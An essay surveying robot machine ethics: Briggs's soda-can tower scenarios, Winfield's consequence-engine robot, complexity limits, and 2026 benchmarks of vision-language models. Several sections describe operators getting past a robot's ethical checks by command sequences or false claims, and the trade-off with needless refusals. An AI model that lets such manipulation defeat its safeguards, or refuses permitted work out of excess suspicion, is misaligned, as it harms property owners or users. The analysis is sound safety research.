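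People foresee the effects of their actions so easily that they rarely notice doing it. Dennett's example is making a midnight snack, which depends on knowing that beer poured into a glass is no longer in the bottle and that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives. He thinks we know trillions of such things and cannot be storing them as a list. We also have to find the relevant ones quickly, because intelligence requires solving problems in a reasonable amount of time.

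### M1 and the red tower

Briggs puts a robot like R1 in the soda-can room and calls it M1. The red tower belongs to somebody who is absent, and the operator owns the other towers. M1 refuses the command "knock down the red tower", but it obeys simple commands to go straight, turn left, turn right or go backwards. The operator steers M1 until it faces the red tower, then says "go straight", and M1 drives into the tower.

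M1 had data on where the tower was and who owned it, but no rule for inferring that driving forward would knock it down. The ethical reasoner therefore never received that statement and had no basis for rejecting the action.

The programmer can easily add the missing rule that going straight will destroy a can tower directly in front of M1. But the red tower may be hidden behind a green one, or M1 may knock over a green tower, which it is allowed to do, and that tower may fall against the red one. Each case needs another rule, and often better perception as well. Briggs says the programmer's task becomes a nightmare if M1 can also move towers, repaint them and throw things.

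Repainting is perhaps the most difficult of these cases. Suppose the operator tells M1 to paint the red tower green. No tower falls, so the ethical rule permits it. But M1 identifies owners by colour, so tomorrow it will treat the operator as the tower's owner. To refuse the paint job, M1 would have to predict how repainting the tower would change its own future inputs.

Even if a programmer wrote every rule that could matter, M1 would still have R1D1's problem, because it would have to work through the rules' consequences. With four movement commands, an operator can give about a million different sequences of ten commands (4¹⁰), and with eight, more than a billion. Briggs points out that nobody would want an armed robot under enemy attack to examine millions of ways its operator might be misusing it. He fears that the prospect of such paralysis might persuade decision-makers to leave out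 ethical controls altogether.

The problem is somewhat less severe than it looks from the numbers, because M1 receives its commands one at a time and needn't foresee the operator's whole plan. It can obey "turn left" and refuse only the last "go straight". This works whenever the harm follows directly from the final command and M1 can predict it, but not for the paint job, where the harmful step looks harmless at the time.

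M1 could also reason backwards from the forbidden outcome. There is only one tower to protect, so a rule like "stay half a metre away from the red tower, and don't move, topple or paint anything within two metres of it" would cover most of these tricks with almost no computation. M1 would refuse some harmless commands, but it could still act. This shortcut works only because the ethics is so simple. In a kitchen there are many ways to do harm, and no programmer could write rules like this to protect everything that matters and still let the robot cook.

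Briggs later worked on a system that addresses part of this problem. *Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots* (Scheutz, Malle and Briggs, 2015) presents a first attempt at action software that detects "(some) norm violations" and consults an ethical reasoner about dilemmas. The software also records what it did and any resulting states that might have violated norms, so that the robot can justify its actions afterwards.

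### An override and a guilt counter

Briggs discusses two devices Arkin proposed that might limit the damage. One is a "responsibility adviser", which lets a human override the ethical governor after entering credentials. The system stores the person's identity for later review. Arkin mainly intended the override for cases where the governor misjudges what is permissible, but Briggs notes that it would also free a robot stuck in its calculations.

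The override seems useful against paralysis, at least when someone has time to use it. It doesn't help with M1, because M1's reasoner didn't object when it should have, so there was no refusal to override. It also relies on the operator's good faith, and in Briggs's story the operator causes the trouble. A stored name may deter some people from abusing the override, but not someone who expects to persuade the reviewers.

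The other device is a counter that Arkin calls guilt. When the robot learns or deduces that it has acted unethically, the counter rises and the robot behaves more conservatively. Briggs sees this as a simpler substitute for a full self-diagnosis, since the robot only has to detect that something failed, without identifying which rule or sensor. He suggests thinking of the counter as the robot's trust in its own ethical competence. A similar score for trust in the operator could determine how much computing time the robot spends checking for manipulation, though he adds that someone would first have to work out how to calculate that score.

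The counter has the advantage that detecting a fallen tower is much easier than predicting its fall. But it takes effect only after the first tower is down, and how much it helps then depends on what "conservative" means. If it means demanding more certainty before acting, as a higher threshold τ would in the ethical governor, M1 gains nothing, because it had no estimate of how likely the red tower was to survive and so nothing to compare with the threshold. If it means driving slowly and keeping away from all towers, the counter would help, but M1 would also refuse many commands about green towers that it has always handled correctly.

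### A robot that simulates its options

Programmers can have a robot simulate the consequences of its actions instead of writing them all down. For *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a small wheeled robot that did this, called A after Asimov. They tested it in a 220 by 180 cm arena with a 60 cm square hole that existed only in the software. A second robot, H, stood in for a human who could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it.

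A's "consequence engine" simulates each possible action and scores the danger to everyone involved. In the example that the researchers use to explain it, 0 means safe, 4 a slow collision and 10 a fall into the hole:

| A's action | Danger to A | Danger to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

Under the ethical rule, A picks an action that is safe for itself if the human is equally safe whatever A does. Otherwise it picks the action least dangerous for the human. Here that is "ahead right", which makes A bump into the human before she reaches the hole. Winfield explains on the robotics website Robohub that the engine runs in parallel with the robot's ordinary controller and inhibits actions with bad outcomes.

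The real robot considered about 30 actions, each a move to a point on a grid around the hole and the goal. The simulator ran on a laptop connected by WiFi, about 600 times faster than real time. In half a second it could therefore simulate 300 seconds, enough to run 30 actions for 10 seconds each. It then started again with fresh positions.

A tracking system supplied the positions and headings, and the researchers told A where the hole was, so A hardly had to perceive anything. The experiment is a good test of foresight because A's information about the present was nearly perfect.

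There were three trials. In the first, A was alone, and it avoided the hole and reached its goal every time. In the second, H was heading for the hole. A left its path, drove at H and triggered H's collision avoidance, so that H turned away from the hole. This worked in every run. In the third trial a further stand-in, H2, headed for the hole at the same time, from the same distance. The results of 33 runs were:

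| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| A saved both | 3 |
| A saved one | 16 |
| A saved neither | 14 |

The second trial succeeded partly because of the programmers' foresight. Winfield and colleagues gave A a built-in attraction towards any robot that the simulation showed to be in danger. They say this was not strictly necessary but significantly improved A's reaction times. The simulation detected the danger, but the programmers supplied at least part of the idea that approaching the robot would help. Approaching helped because H swerves when something gets close, which a person looking at her phone may not do.

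### Why A sometimes saved nobody

In the 14 failures, there was clearly time to rescue one of the two robots, according to Winfield's (2014) blog post *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, but the videos show that A "dithers". It starts towards one robot, almost immediately detects the danger to the other and turns round, and by then it is too late to save either. The failures were not errors in predicting who would fall.

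The rule was partly to blame, because it requires A to minimise danger to humans but doesn't cover the case of two humans in equal danger. The researchers deliberately did not add a way of choosing, because they thought ethicists rather than engineers should decide whom to save. That is a reasonable view about whom to save, but a less convincing reason to let A keep changing course, since on almost any ethical theory saving either robot is better than saving neither. A reader's comment under Winfield's post quotes Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, in which a robot faced with two equally bad options chooses at random and sticks to its choice.

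A also made an unusual prediction error. When A simulated driving to H, the simulation assumed that A would complete the journey. Half a second later, the engine ran again with no memory of the previous decision and might send A to H2. If it did, the prediction that H would be safe became false because A had changed course. Each decision may have been correct when A made it, but the sequence of decisions rescued neither H nor H2. A reasoner that judges one action at a time can't detect this problem. It would have to judge whole plans or count the time lost by switching.

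In the 16 runs where A saved only one, the other was apparently too far away to reach in time. A saved both only when it happened to deal with the first very quickly. The simulation's cruder assumptions, such as that H would continue in a straight line, seem to have caused few problems, because A corrected its forecasts twice a second and they became more accurate as it approached.

Noise helped A because small differences in starting position and timing sometimes led the engine to register one danger before the other. A then had only one robot to rescue, as in the second trial. A faster engine with more accurate inputs might well have dithered more often. The researchers deliberately balanced the set-up, so the failure rate of 42% (14 out of 33) does not indicate how often a robot would meet such a dilemma elsewhere.

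Dennis and colleagues later re-created this experiment on a grid, which could not have shown the dithering because the robot could move to any square in a single step and so had no time to change course halfway. Each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The researchers proved, for this grid, that whenever the robot believed the first human was in danger and that it had a safe path to him, he never fell in, as far as the robot believed. They proved the same for the second human. They could not prove that no human ever fell in, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the human.

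### Whether this was an ethical decision

Some critics object that A made no ethical decisions. They argue that every computer makes choices, and that a choice is an ethical decision only if it is part of how the agent develops ethical expertise. A applies a fixed rule and learns nothing from the result, so they say that calling it an ethical decision-maker misleads the public.

Winfield claims less for the robot than the objection might suggest. In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), he reports the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper's view that A is ethical in a limited sense, because it attends to one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of actions. He calls it an "ethical zombie" that has no choice about its rules and can't justify what it did. He still classes it as one of Moor's explicit ethical agents, because it models the outcomes of its options and uses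 ethical rules to choose between them. When a reader of his blog said that the robot had no mind to make up, he agreed that he had used too much "anthropomorphic licence".

The two sides disagree mostly about what "ethical decision" should mean, and the choice of definition doesn't affect whether the robots in the arena fall in. The objection does identify a practical weakness, though. An agent that developed expertise might have stopped dithering after a few runs, but A was as likely to dither on the last run as on the first.

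### Relevance and moral principles

A had one kind of harm to consider and knew where the hole was. Without such restrictions, a robot again has to work out which consequences matter, and some philosophers think this problem has implications for ethics itself. *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?*, by Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons, starts from the view, common in cognitive science, that thinking consists of manipulating representations according to programmable rules. The frame problem, which they also call the relevance problem, has persistently troubled that view. They argue that its lessons carry over to morality, and they base their doubts about exceptionless principles on those lessons.

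M1 suggests why one might think so. A programmer can write "do not destroy other people's property", but each new trick of the operator's shows that the robot also needs to know about hidden towers, falling towers and paint, and the programmer can't predict from the principle which of these will come up next. If people cope with such cases without a complete set of rules, perhaps no complete set exists.

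The argument is weakest in going from how people think to what morality is. The principle "Do whatever has the best consequences" has no exceptions. Nobody can apply it exactly, because nobody can foresee all the consequences, but it might still be true. If so, the frame problem would limit how we use moral principles without affecting which ones are correct. Horgan and Timmons could reply that a morality nobody can master is a poor guide to conduct. That seems fair, but it is a further premise, which a utilitarian would probably reject.

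The philosopher Jerry Fodor drew the stronger conclusion from the frame problem that the interesting activities of the mind cannot be modelled computationally at all. If he were right, Briggs's hope that nothing in principle prevents a solution would be misplaced. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* replies that Fodor's argument rests on a standard of rationality that no agent could satisfy. If the standard is one that an agent could meet, his argument no longer gives a reason to think that minds are impossible to model in principle. Similarly, M1 doesn't have to consider everything that might be relevant, only enough to leave other people's towers standing about as reliably as a careful person would.

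### The computational cost

Even if a problem can be solved in principle, the solution may take too long to compute. Stenseke (2025) uses complexity theory to examine this in *How to build nice robots*, a doctoral thesis at Lund University that builds on his *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023). Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n². A problem that needs more, such as 2ⁿ steps, is intractable. For n = 60, n² is 3,600 and 2ⁿ is about 10¹⁸. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would need a few millionths of a second for n² steps and about 37 years for 2ⁿ steps.

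Stenseke argues that, unless something constrains the problem, moral decisions are intractable in this sense if they involve planning, causal inference, changing or partly hidden surroundings, other agents' strategies, logic or learning. Nearly every decision a robot might face involves at least one of these. He concludes that there is an uncomfortable trade-off between doing what is right according to a moral theory and doing what is feasible.

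Winfield's robot shows why looking further ahead can take too much computation, and how to reduce it. Within its half-second limit, the robot could simulate 30 actions for 10 seconds each. Considering plans of three such actions in a row might have cured the dithering, but there are 30³ = 27,000 of these plans, and simulating each separately for 30 seconds would have taken the same computer more than 22 minutes. H would have been in the hole for most of that time. The designers could instead have made the robot compare just two plans, "rescue H and keep going" and "rescue H2 and keep going", which would have taken very little computation. Nearly all of that reduction comes from restricting which plans the robot considers, and somebody has to know that the restriction leaves out nothing important.

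Stenseke thinks fixed rules only look simpler than forecasts, because knowing whether a rule applies in a given situation may take a vast amount of knowledge. M1 had a single rule and failed because it didn't know enough to tell when the rule applied. A robot can learn by trial and error what knocks towers over, but it has to knock some over to do so, and in some environments a single mistake is catastrophic. The "no free lunch" theorem also implies that no learning method performs well on every task after training on a fixed amount of data, so every learner has to rely on assumptions about the problems it will meet.

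Results of this kind usually concern the hardest instances of a problem, and the instances a robot meets may be much easier. Stenseke himself argues that human moral thinking must be tractable too. People evidently avoid destroying each other's property most of the time, so good approximations exist, but an engineer can't tell from this how to program one.

### Learned common sense

An obvious objection is that this describes only earlier robots. Engineers no longer write inference rules by hand when a model trained on large amounts of text and images will do instead. A current vision-language model will almost certainly predict that a tower of cans falls when a robot drives into it, without first proving anything about the colour of the walls. It would probably also identify the bomb on the wagon.

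This seems right, and it makes the original examples much less convincing, but it leaves open how well such models predict what will happen in a particular scene. *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tested 30 models on pictures of chain reactions. In each picture, somebody pushes a ball, which sets off three to five mechanisms such as ledges, pendulums, seesaws with spikes and rows of dominoes. The model has to say which people in the picture will die, and a physics simulator supplies the correct answers.

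The 854 pictures form 427 pairs. The pictures in each pair differ slightly in one quantity, such as the width of a counterweight, and that difference determines whether one particular person lives. A model that gives the same answer for both pictures is right about that person exactly half the time. The best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, were right about that person at most 75% of the time. They predicted every fate correctly in both pictures for at most 40% of the pairs.

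Ferrara then gave the models hints, and the effects bear directly on the frame problem. If the models' main difficulty were working out which step matters, pointing to that step should have helped a lot. It helped little. Replacing the picture with exact coordinates also made little difference, so misreading the picture was not the main difficulty either. But when the hint set out the deciding calculation with the numbers it needed, the same models were right about the person 80% to 92% of the time. They seem to know that a heavy ball tips a seesaw, but not to work out unprompted whether this ball is heavy enough. (Part of the improvement must come from the numbers themselves, since the hint includes speeds that nobody could read off a still picture.)

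In the soda-can room, the robot similarly has to predict whether a falling green tower will reach the red one. General knowledge is enough if the towers are 60 cm high and stand 3 metres apart, but the robot needs to know the exact distance if they stand 55 or 65 cm apart.

The test is harder than ordinary life in one respect, because Ferrara chose scenes close to a tipping point. A robot with enough room can avoid such cases, as M1 would with its fence around the red tower. In a crowded kitchen it may not have enough room, and a hazard may also appear halfway through a task, when the prediction is out of date.

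*PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on real and AI-generated videos, and also found substantial weaknesses in reasoning about physical events and judging whether they were plausible. It reports a persistent gap between recognising what is in a scene and understanding its physics. The test questions distinguish between whether an event occurs and its exact size or position, such as whether an object stops at a line or just before it.

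The models in Ferrara's test had to answer without tools. A robot could instead use a learned model to describe the scene and then pass the description to a physics simulator. This would amount to Winfield's consequence engine with far more common sense in how it interprets the scene. The combination may well work much better than either part alone, but Ferrara did not test it. The simulator would still need numbers for weight and friction. Ferrara gave the models the densities of stone and wood, whereas Peng and colleagues include questions about quantities, such as friction, that a model cannot determine from visual evidence alone. A robot can sometimes find these out by gently pushing an object, but it should not try this on somebody else's tower, which might fall.

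## When people give the robot false information

A robot can sometimes find out how heavy an object is by pushing it. But to learn whether the absent owner of the red tower gave it away last night, it has to rely on testimony, such as what an operator in the room says or what a clerk once entered in the ownership database.

Better sensors do little to help a robot tell whether what people say is true. A better microphone or camera lets it hear the operator or see his face more clearly, but a false claim about what happened last night can sound exactly like a true one. Asking a second person helps only if she isn't repeating what the first person told her.

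Unlike sensor errors, false statements can also be targeted. A yellow lamp distorts colours regardless of who owns the towers, but a saboteur can watch what the robot refuses to do and then choose a false statement that removes its objection, so his lies come where they do the most harm. Briggs thinks the danger of deceit is greatest when an operator orders something unethical, which is the situation ethical reasoners are meant to handle.

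A liar and an honest person who is mistaken can both put the same false statement into the robot's description of the situation. The honest person will usually withdraw an order based on it once she learns the facts. The liar already believes the statement is false and wants the robot to believe it, so he will try something else.

### From gullible to paranoid

Most dialogue systems help cooperative users with tasks like booking a flight. Their designers can assume that users follow what the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quality, which is not to say things they believe are false or have no grounds for. Briggs imagines a soda-can robot built on this assumption and calls it GI-1, for "gullible idiot".

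GI-1 refuses to knock down the red tower or to drive straight ahead when the tower is in front of it. The operator then tells GI-1 that its sensor is malfunctioning and that the tower is really green. GI-1 accepts this and drives into the tower.

The next design, GI-2, can test its own sensors and gives their readings priority over what people say. When the operator tries the same trick, it replies that its sensors are working and that he must be mistaken. He then claims that just before the experiment, the former owner told him he could have the red tower. GI-2 can't sense anything that contradicts this, so it knocks the tower down.

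The third design is GI/PS-1 (PS for "paranoid skeptic"). It believes the operator until he orders something unethical, and then believes nothing he says. The saboteur gives up. But when Briggs's imaginary designers show the robot to the public, users complain that it stops working. One user had forgotten which tower was which and accidentally gave a forbidden order, after which the robot wouldn't believe any explanation of the mistake.

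To illustrate the trade-off, suppose an operator responds to 1,000 of a robot's refusals by giving a reason why the act is permissible, and 950 of these reasons are true.

| Robot's policy | Wrongful destructions | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Believe every reason | 50 | 0 |
| Believe no reason | 0 | 950 |
| Judge each reason, with 90% accuracy either way | 5 | 95 |

If a robot can't tell true reasons from false ones, it can accept fewer false reasons only by rejecting more true ones, and vice versa. GI-2 checks its sensors, which exposes the false reasons about colour but none of those about gifts and sales.

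Even GI/PS-1 is less secure than Briggs's story suggests. It becomes suspicious only when it detects an unethical order. If the saboteur claims at the start that the owner gave him the red tower, GI/PS-1 will believe him, and his later order to destroy the tower will not look unethical.

### What the operator knows and wants

Briggs concludes that the robot must be able to distinguish people who intend to do wrong from people who don't. In the soda-can room, it would need to establish three facts:

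1. The operator knows the rule against knocking down towers one doesn't own.
2. He is aware that his command will destroy the prohibited tower.
3. Knowing both of these things, he still wants the robot to go ahead.

Briggs suggests that the robot could find out by talking to the operator. In his sample dialogue, the operator orders the robot to knock down the red tower, and the robot answers that destroying other people's towers is unethical. When the operator then says "go straight", the robot objects that this would knock down the red tower, and the operator replies, "Oh, right. Sorry..."

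The robot tells the operator the rule in its first answer and the consequence in its second. If he was listening, it can therefore take the first two facts as established without working out what he knew beforehand. His apology then establishes the third.

The three facts don't quite cover every honest mistake. An operator may mistakenly believe that the owner gave him the tower. He knows the rule, knows which tower will fall and still wants it down. Strictly speaking, he fails the second condition because he doesn't realise that the tower is prohibited, but the robot will discover this only if it asks him who he thinks owns the tower.

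Briggs admits that the method is partly circular, because the robot would be deciding whether to trust a person's statements by interpreting more statements from the same person. Suppose that 100 operators give an order that would topple the red tower. 80 haven't noticed the consequence, 15 really were given the tower, and 5 are saboteurs. The robot explains what would happen, and the 80 apologise. The other 20 all say "it's mine now". The conversation resolves 80 of the cases, but saboteurs now make up a quarter of the people still insisting, up from 5% of the original group, and the robot can't identify them from what they say.

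Bayes' rule shows why. For any answer a,

odds of lying after a = odds of lying before a × P(a | liar) / P(a | honest person).

If a liar and a true owner would both say "it's mine now", the last fraction is 1, and the answer doesn't help the robot tell them apart.

The robot can partly escape the circle by judging the operator by statements it can check. GI-2 missed a good opportunity to do this when it caught the operator making a false claim about its sensor and then believed his very next claim. Suppose 1 operator in 100 is a saboteur, and saboteurs make such a false claim half the time but honest operators only 2% of the time. The claim then multiplies the odds of sabotage by 25, raising its probability from 1% to about 20%. That would justify telephoning the owner, but not ignoring everything the operator says. A patient saboteur could still defeat this method by telling the truth about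 everything the robot can check and lying only about the gift.

Briggs points to work by Will Bridewell and Alistair Isaac on a similar problem in medicine. Some patients who ask for painkillers are addicts who have invented a complaint, and a doctor has to judge this largely from the conversation. Bridewell and Isaac propose abductive reasoning, which means looking for the hypothesis that best explains what the patient says, including ill intent and ignorance. Briggs thinks the approach would transfer easily to the soda-can room. It would at least give the robot more options than total trust or total distrust.

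### "I will catch you"

Briggs and his colleague Matthias Scheutz later programmed a real robot to turn down orders. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five questions that a robot should settle before it accepts a directive, meaning a request or command, to do X:

- Knowledge: does it know how to do X?
- Capacity: is it physically able to do X?
- Priority and timing: can it do X right now?
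- Social role: does its role oblige it to do X for this person?
- Permissibility: would doing X violate any norm?

Their software combines the last two questions in one rule. Agent α adopts φ as a goal if

obl(α, φ) and not per(α, ¬φ),

that is, if α has an obligation to achieve φ and no permission to refrain. The obligation depends on who is speaking. A supervisor's wishes create an obligation to pursue ordinary goals, while some goals are reserved for an administrator. Permission to refrain comes from a single principle in the demonstration, which says that any agent may decline an unsafe goal. A goal is unsafe if achieving it might harm someone, including the robot.

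In the demonstration, a Nao robot stands at the edge of a surface, and a person tells it to walk forward. The robot accepts the goal because it has no beliefs yet about any danger. Its walking routine first checks the sonar, which detects no support ahead. The routine stops and stores the lack of support as a belief, and the robot says that it can't walk forward because there is no support. When the person repeats the order, the stored belief implies that walking is unsafe, so the robot doesn't adopt the goal or check the sonar, and replies "But, it is unsafe." The person then says "I will catch you", and the robot says "Okay" and walks at the next order.

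The programmers hand-coded much of this. They wrote the rule that moving forward at an edge may cause harm, and allowed for exceptions. They also hand-coded the function that looks up which facts to mention in a refusal, though they wanted a more general mechanism. The sonar supplied one morally relevant fact, that there was no support ahead.

The robot withdraws its objection as soon as the person promises to catch it. None of the published rules checks whether the person is close enough to do so, or intends to. The robot has GI-2's weakness because its sonar can confirm that there is a drop but not that the person will keep the promise. Relying on the promise is defensible when only the robot is at risk and a colleague vouches for its safety, but it would not be enough if the robot were pushing a patient in a wheelchair.

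The question about social role gives some protection against lies, because the robot can refuse a stranger without judging whether his story is true. Briggs and Scheutz also demonstrated this kind of refusal. But the question doesn't protect against Briggs's saboteur, who is the robot's legitimate operator. Briggs and Scheutz called all these interactions proofs of concept and planned more systematic tests, including one in which people would tell a Nao robot to knock down soda-can towers.

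### How people respond to a refusal

*Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier experiments that used such towers to study the people rather than the robot. Participants arrived as a Nao robot was finishing a red tower, and their task was to have it knock down towers of several colours. It obeyed until they chose the red one. Then it protested, and if they persisted, it eventually showed signs of distress. It gave in after three repeated requests.

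When the robot first protested, nearly everyone who still had other towers left sent it to one of those instead. Those who came back to the red tower usually repeated the order, but between a third and a half of the participants ended the task before the robot had made all its protests. The effect also appeared with a robot of a different shape and with typed messages instead of speech.

These results partly support the clarifying dialogue, since many people do reconsider when a robot objects. They also suggest that repeating an order is poor evidence of malice. The experimenters had asked participants to have towers knocked down, so someone who repeated the order may only have been following instructions. The studies did not test whether a robot can recognise a bad order, because a hidden person controlled the robot.

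A robot that is unsure of someone's intentions also has to decide how firmly to object. In another experiment that Briggs and colleagues describe, 58 people watched videos of a Pepper robot with two people playing Battleship. One player leaves the room, and the other asks the robot either to give a hint or to check the absent player's wallet for money. The robot responds with a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me...?") or a rebuke. Viewers found the rebuke much too harsh for the hint request and liked the robot less for it. They found the question somewhat too mild for the wallet request, but this reduced their liking for the robot much less.

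Politeness therefore seems safer when the robot might be talking to someone who has made an honest mistake. But Briggs and colleagues cite evidence that asking for clarification of an improper request, instead of rejecting it outright, could have a bad influence on the person who made it and on bystanders. Briggs's dialogue may largely avoid this problem, because the robot says that the act is unethical before it discusses anything else.

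They recommend giving robots a model of blame, based on how people judge each other. In their model, someone who caused a violation is to blame if he acted intentionally, or if he had both a duty and the ability to prevent it. The user who mixed up the towers would deserve little blame or none, depending on how easily he could have checked. To apply the model, the robot still has to know what the user intended, and the model doesn't include a way to find that out.

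### Orders that don't fit the scene

Language models contain far more information about how people talk than any of these robots did. A current model would almost certainly interpret "Oh, right. Sorry" as a sign of an honest mistake, and it might well flag it as suspicious if an operator acquired the red tower just after the robot refused to touch it. But a model that plans a robot's actions also has to detect, without a prompt, that something is wrong with an order.

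Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, tested whether vision-language models abstain when given instructions a robot should not simply carry out. They wrote software that generates such instructions from images in five robotics datasets. Some of the instructions are ambiguous, some are physically impossible, and some rest on a false premise, such as a request for the cup on a table that has no cup. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on only 39.0% of the 6,069 instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google designed for planning robot actions, abstained on 16.5%.

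These low rates suggest that many planners behave like GI-1 even when the picture contradicts the speaker. But a robot that refused every order would score 100% on such a test, so the score should be reported alongside a figure for needless refusals. We would also learn little from a high score about how a model handles lies, because a lie such as "The owner gave me the red tower" is clear, physically possible and consistent with everything in view.

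Skill in conversation may not carry over to controlling a robot either. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) compares how models respond to harmful tasks in text with how they respond when controlling a robot. According to its subtitle, refusal "does not survive robot control".

Other researchers focus on letting robots ask before refusing, which GI/PS-1 could not do. *CATWAY* (2026) is about robots that choose between executing an order, asking about it and refusing it, and it reviews earlier systems of this kind. One of them, CLARA, first checks whether its uncertainty about a command exceeds a threshold, then works out whether the command is ambiguous or impossible to carry out. The robot should ask about an ambiguous command and refuse an impossible one. Two proposals from outside robotics instead compare the expected losses or benefits of acting, asking and abstaining. They rely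 on calibrated confidence, meaning that when a system is 80% confident, it should be right about 80% of the time. Researchers have so far tested these two proposals only in simulation.

It is easy to overlook the difference between asking a question and refusing when evaluating a robot. *CATWAY* mentions a recent benchmark that counts both as the same outcome. A question would have solved the problem for the user who mixed up the towers, but the robot refused and she couldn't use it.

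### A school bus in Austin

A well-meaning person can mislead a machine as effectively as a saboteur can. The NTSB's preliminary record *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case from 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas. A school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended, so Texas law required other drivers to stop. An empty car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop.

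The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises driverless cars from a distance. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the stop, and nobody crashed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its record doesn't explain why the assistant gave the wrong answer.

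All seven driverless-vehicle companies that Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned claimed their systems would ignore dangerous guidance from remote assistants, but the office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that Aurora's trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. Waymo's reply in the same collection says its system can reject suggestions, citing a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

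Such a safeguard can help in the cyclist example because a car can compare a suggested path with what its sensors detect and reject the path if something is in the way. But the car in Austin had asked about a fact, presumably because it wasn't sure of the answer, so it had much less to check the reply against. The road past the bus may have been clear, but whether the car was allowed to use it depended on the signals, and the assistant had just said that none were active.

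The car could still have weighed the answer against its own evidence. Suppose it was 90% sure that the signals were active, and that assistants get such questions wrong 1% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%,

or about 1 in 12. The assistant is probably right, but the car should still wait if passing a loading school bus is more than 11 times as bad as waiting for nothing, which it surely is. These figures are made up, and they assume that the assistant's errors are independent of the car's doubts. If both relied on the same unclear camera image, the "No" would be weaker evidence and the case for waiting stronger.

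Human error doesn't explain all the school-bus violations by Waymo's cars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes an earlier group to its software. The cars had a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. An update in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on because the software wrongly determined that they were blocking it. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. It had corrected the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025.

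The Austin case happened two months later. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the correction was complete. The agency will also investigate what caused the later incidents, and until it publishes its findings, nobody can say how many involved a remote assistant. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their assistants intervene, so outsiders can't calculate how often the assistants are wrong.

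## Moral judgement from words and from images

The driverless taxi in Austin had to query a person about what was in front of it. Briggs's robots also need something to describe the scene in words before a rule can apply to it. One way to avoid errors in this step is to remove it. A vision-language model takes a picture and an instruction together and outputs a decision, apparently without anyone first turning the scene into predicates. If the same network handles both perception and judgement, there may be no gap between them.

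### Where the interface goes

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *IS-Bench*, had such models plan for a simulated household robot. At each step, the model receives:

- an instruction, such as "cook noodles"
- pictures from five cameras, one of them overhead
- a list of the objects that the robot can handle
- a few worked examples
- a record of what the robot has done so far.

The model outputs one of 18 skills and the objects to use it on, for instance PLACE_ON_TOP with an apple and a plate. The simulator carries out the skill and takes new pictures, and the cycle repeats until the model outputs DONE.

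A conversion still takes place, but inside the model. In LLaMA-3.2-90B, for example, a network trained on images turns the picture into numbers, and an adapter feeds these into a language model. The numbers serve the same purpose as the blackboard in the ethical governor, except that nobody can read them as statements. If the governor permits an attack on a cemetery, an engineer can check the blackboard and find that no component posted a landmark. An engineer can ask a vision-language model what it sees, but the answer is a separate output and may not reflect what the decision depended on.

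People also still write part of the interface. The list of objects specifies what there is to handle, and the list of skills limits what the model can do. Lu and colleagues could not easily express a principle like "close the door gently" in the simulator's symbols, so they tested only whether models mentioned such principles, not whether the robot followed them.

So the conversion still takes place, but at a different point, and its reliability is an empirical question. One way to test it is to give a model the same situation in words and in a picture and see whether its verdict changes.

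### One dilemma in three formats

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, ran this comparison on six models. Their software, the Moral Dilemma Simulation, generates variations on 23 dilemmas. In one of them, a driver whose brakes have failed is heading for six people and could turn and kill three others instead. The software draws each case in the style of a video game and prints the description of the dilemma in the picture. It produced 84,240 samples, which the models received in three formats:

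- Text: the model gets the written description.
- Caption: the model first describes the picture and copies out the printed words, then answers from what it has written, without the picture.
- Image: the model gets only the picture.

In every format, the model had to answer yes or no and nothing else.

In 2,105 of the samples, only the numbers of people varied. At one extreme, acting would save one person for every ten it killed, and at the other it would save ten for every one. LLaMA-3.2-90B agreed to act in roughly these proportions of cases:

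| Format | Saves 1 for every 10 killed | Saves 10 for every 1 killed |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 10% | 60% |
| Image | 30–35% | 30–35% |

When the dilemmas were presented in pictures rather than words, the model was about three times as likely to approve killing ten people to save one, and about half as likely to approve killing one to save ten. Its answers had almost stopped depending on how many people would die, but they had not become more reckless or more cautious overall.

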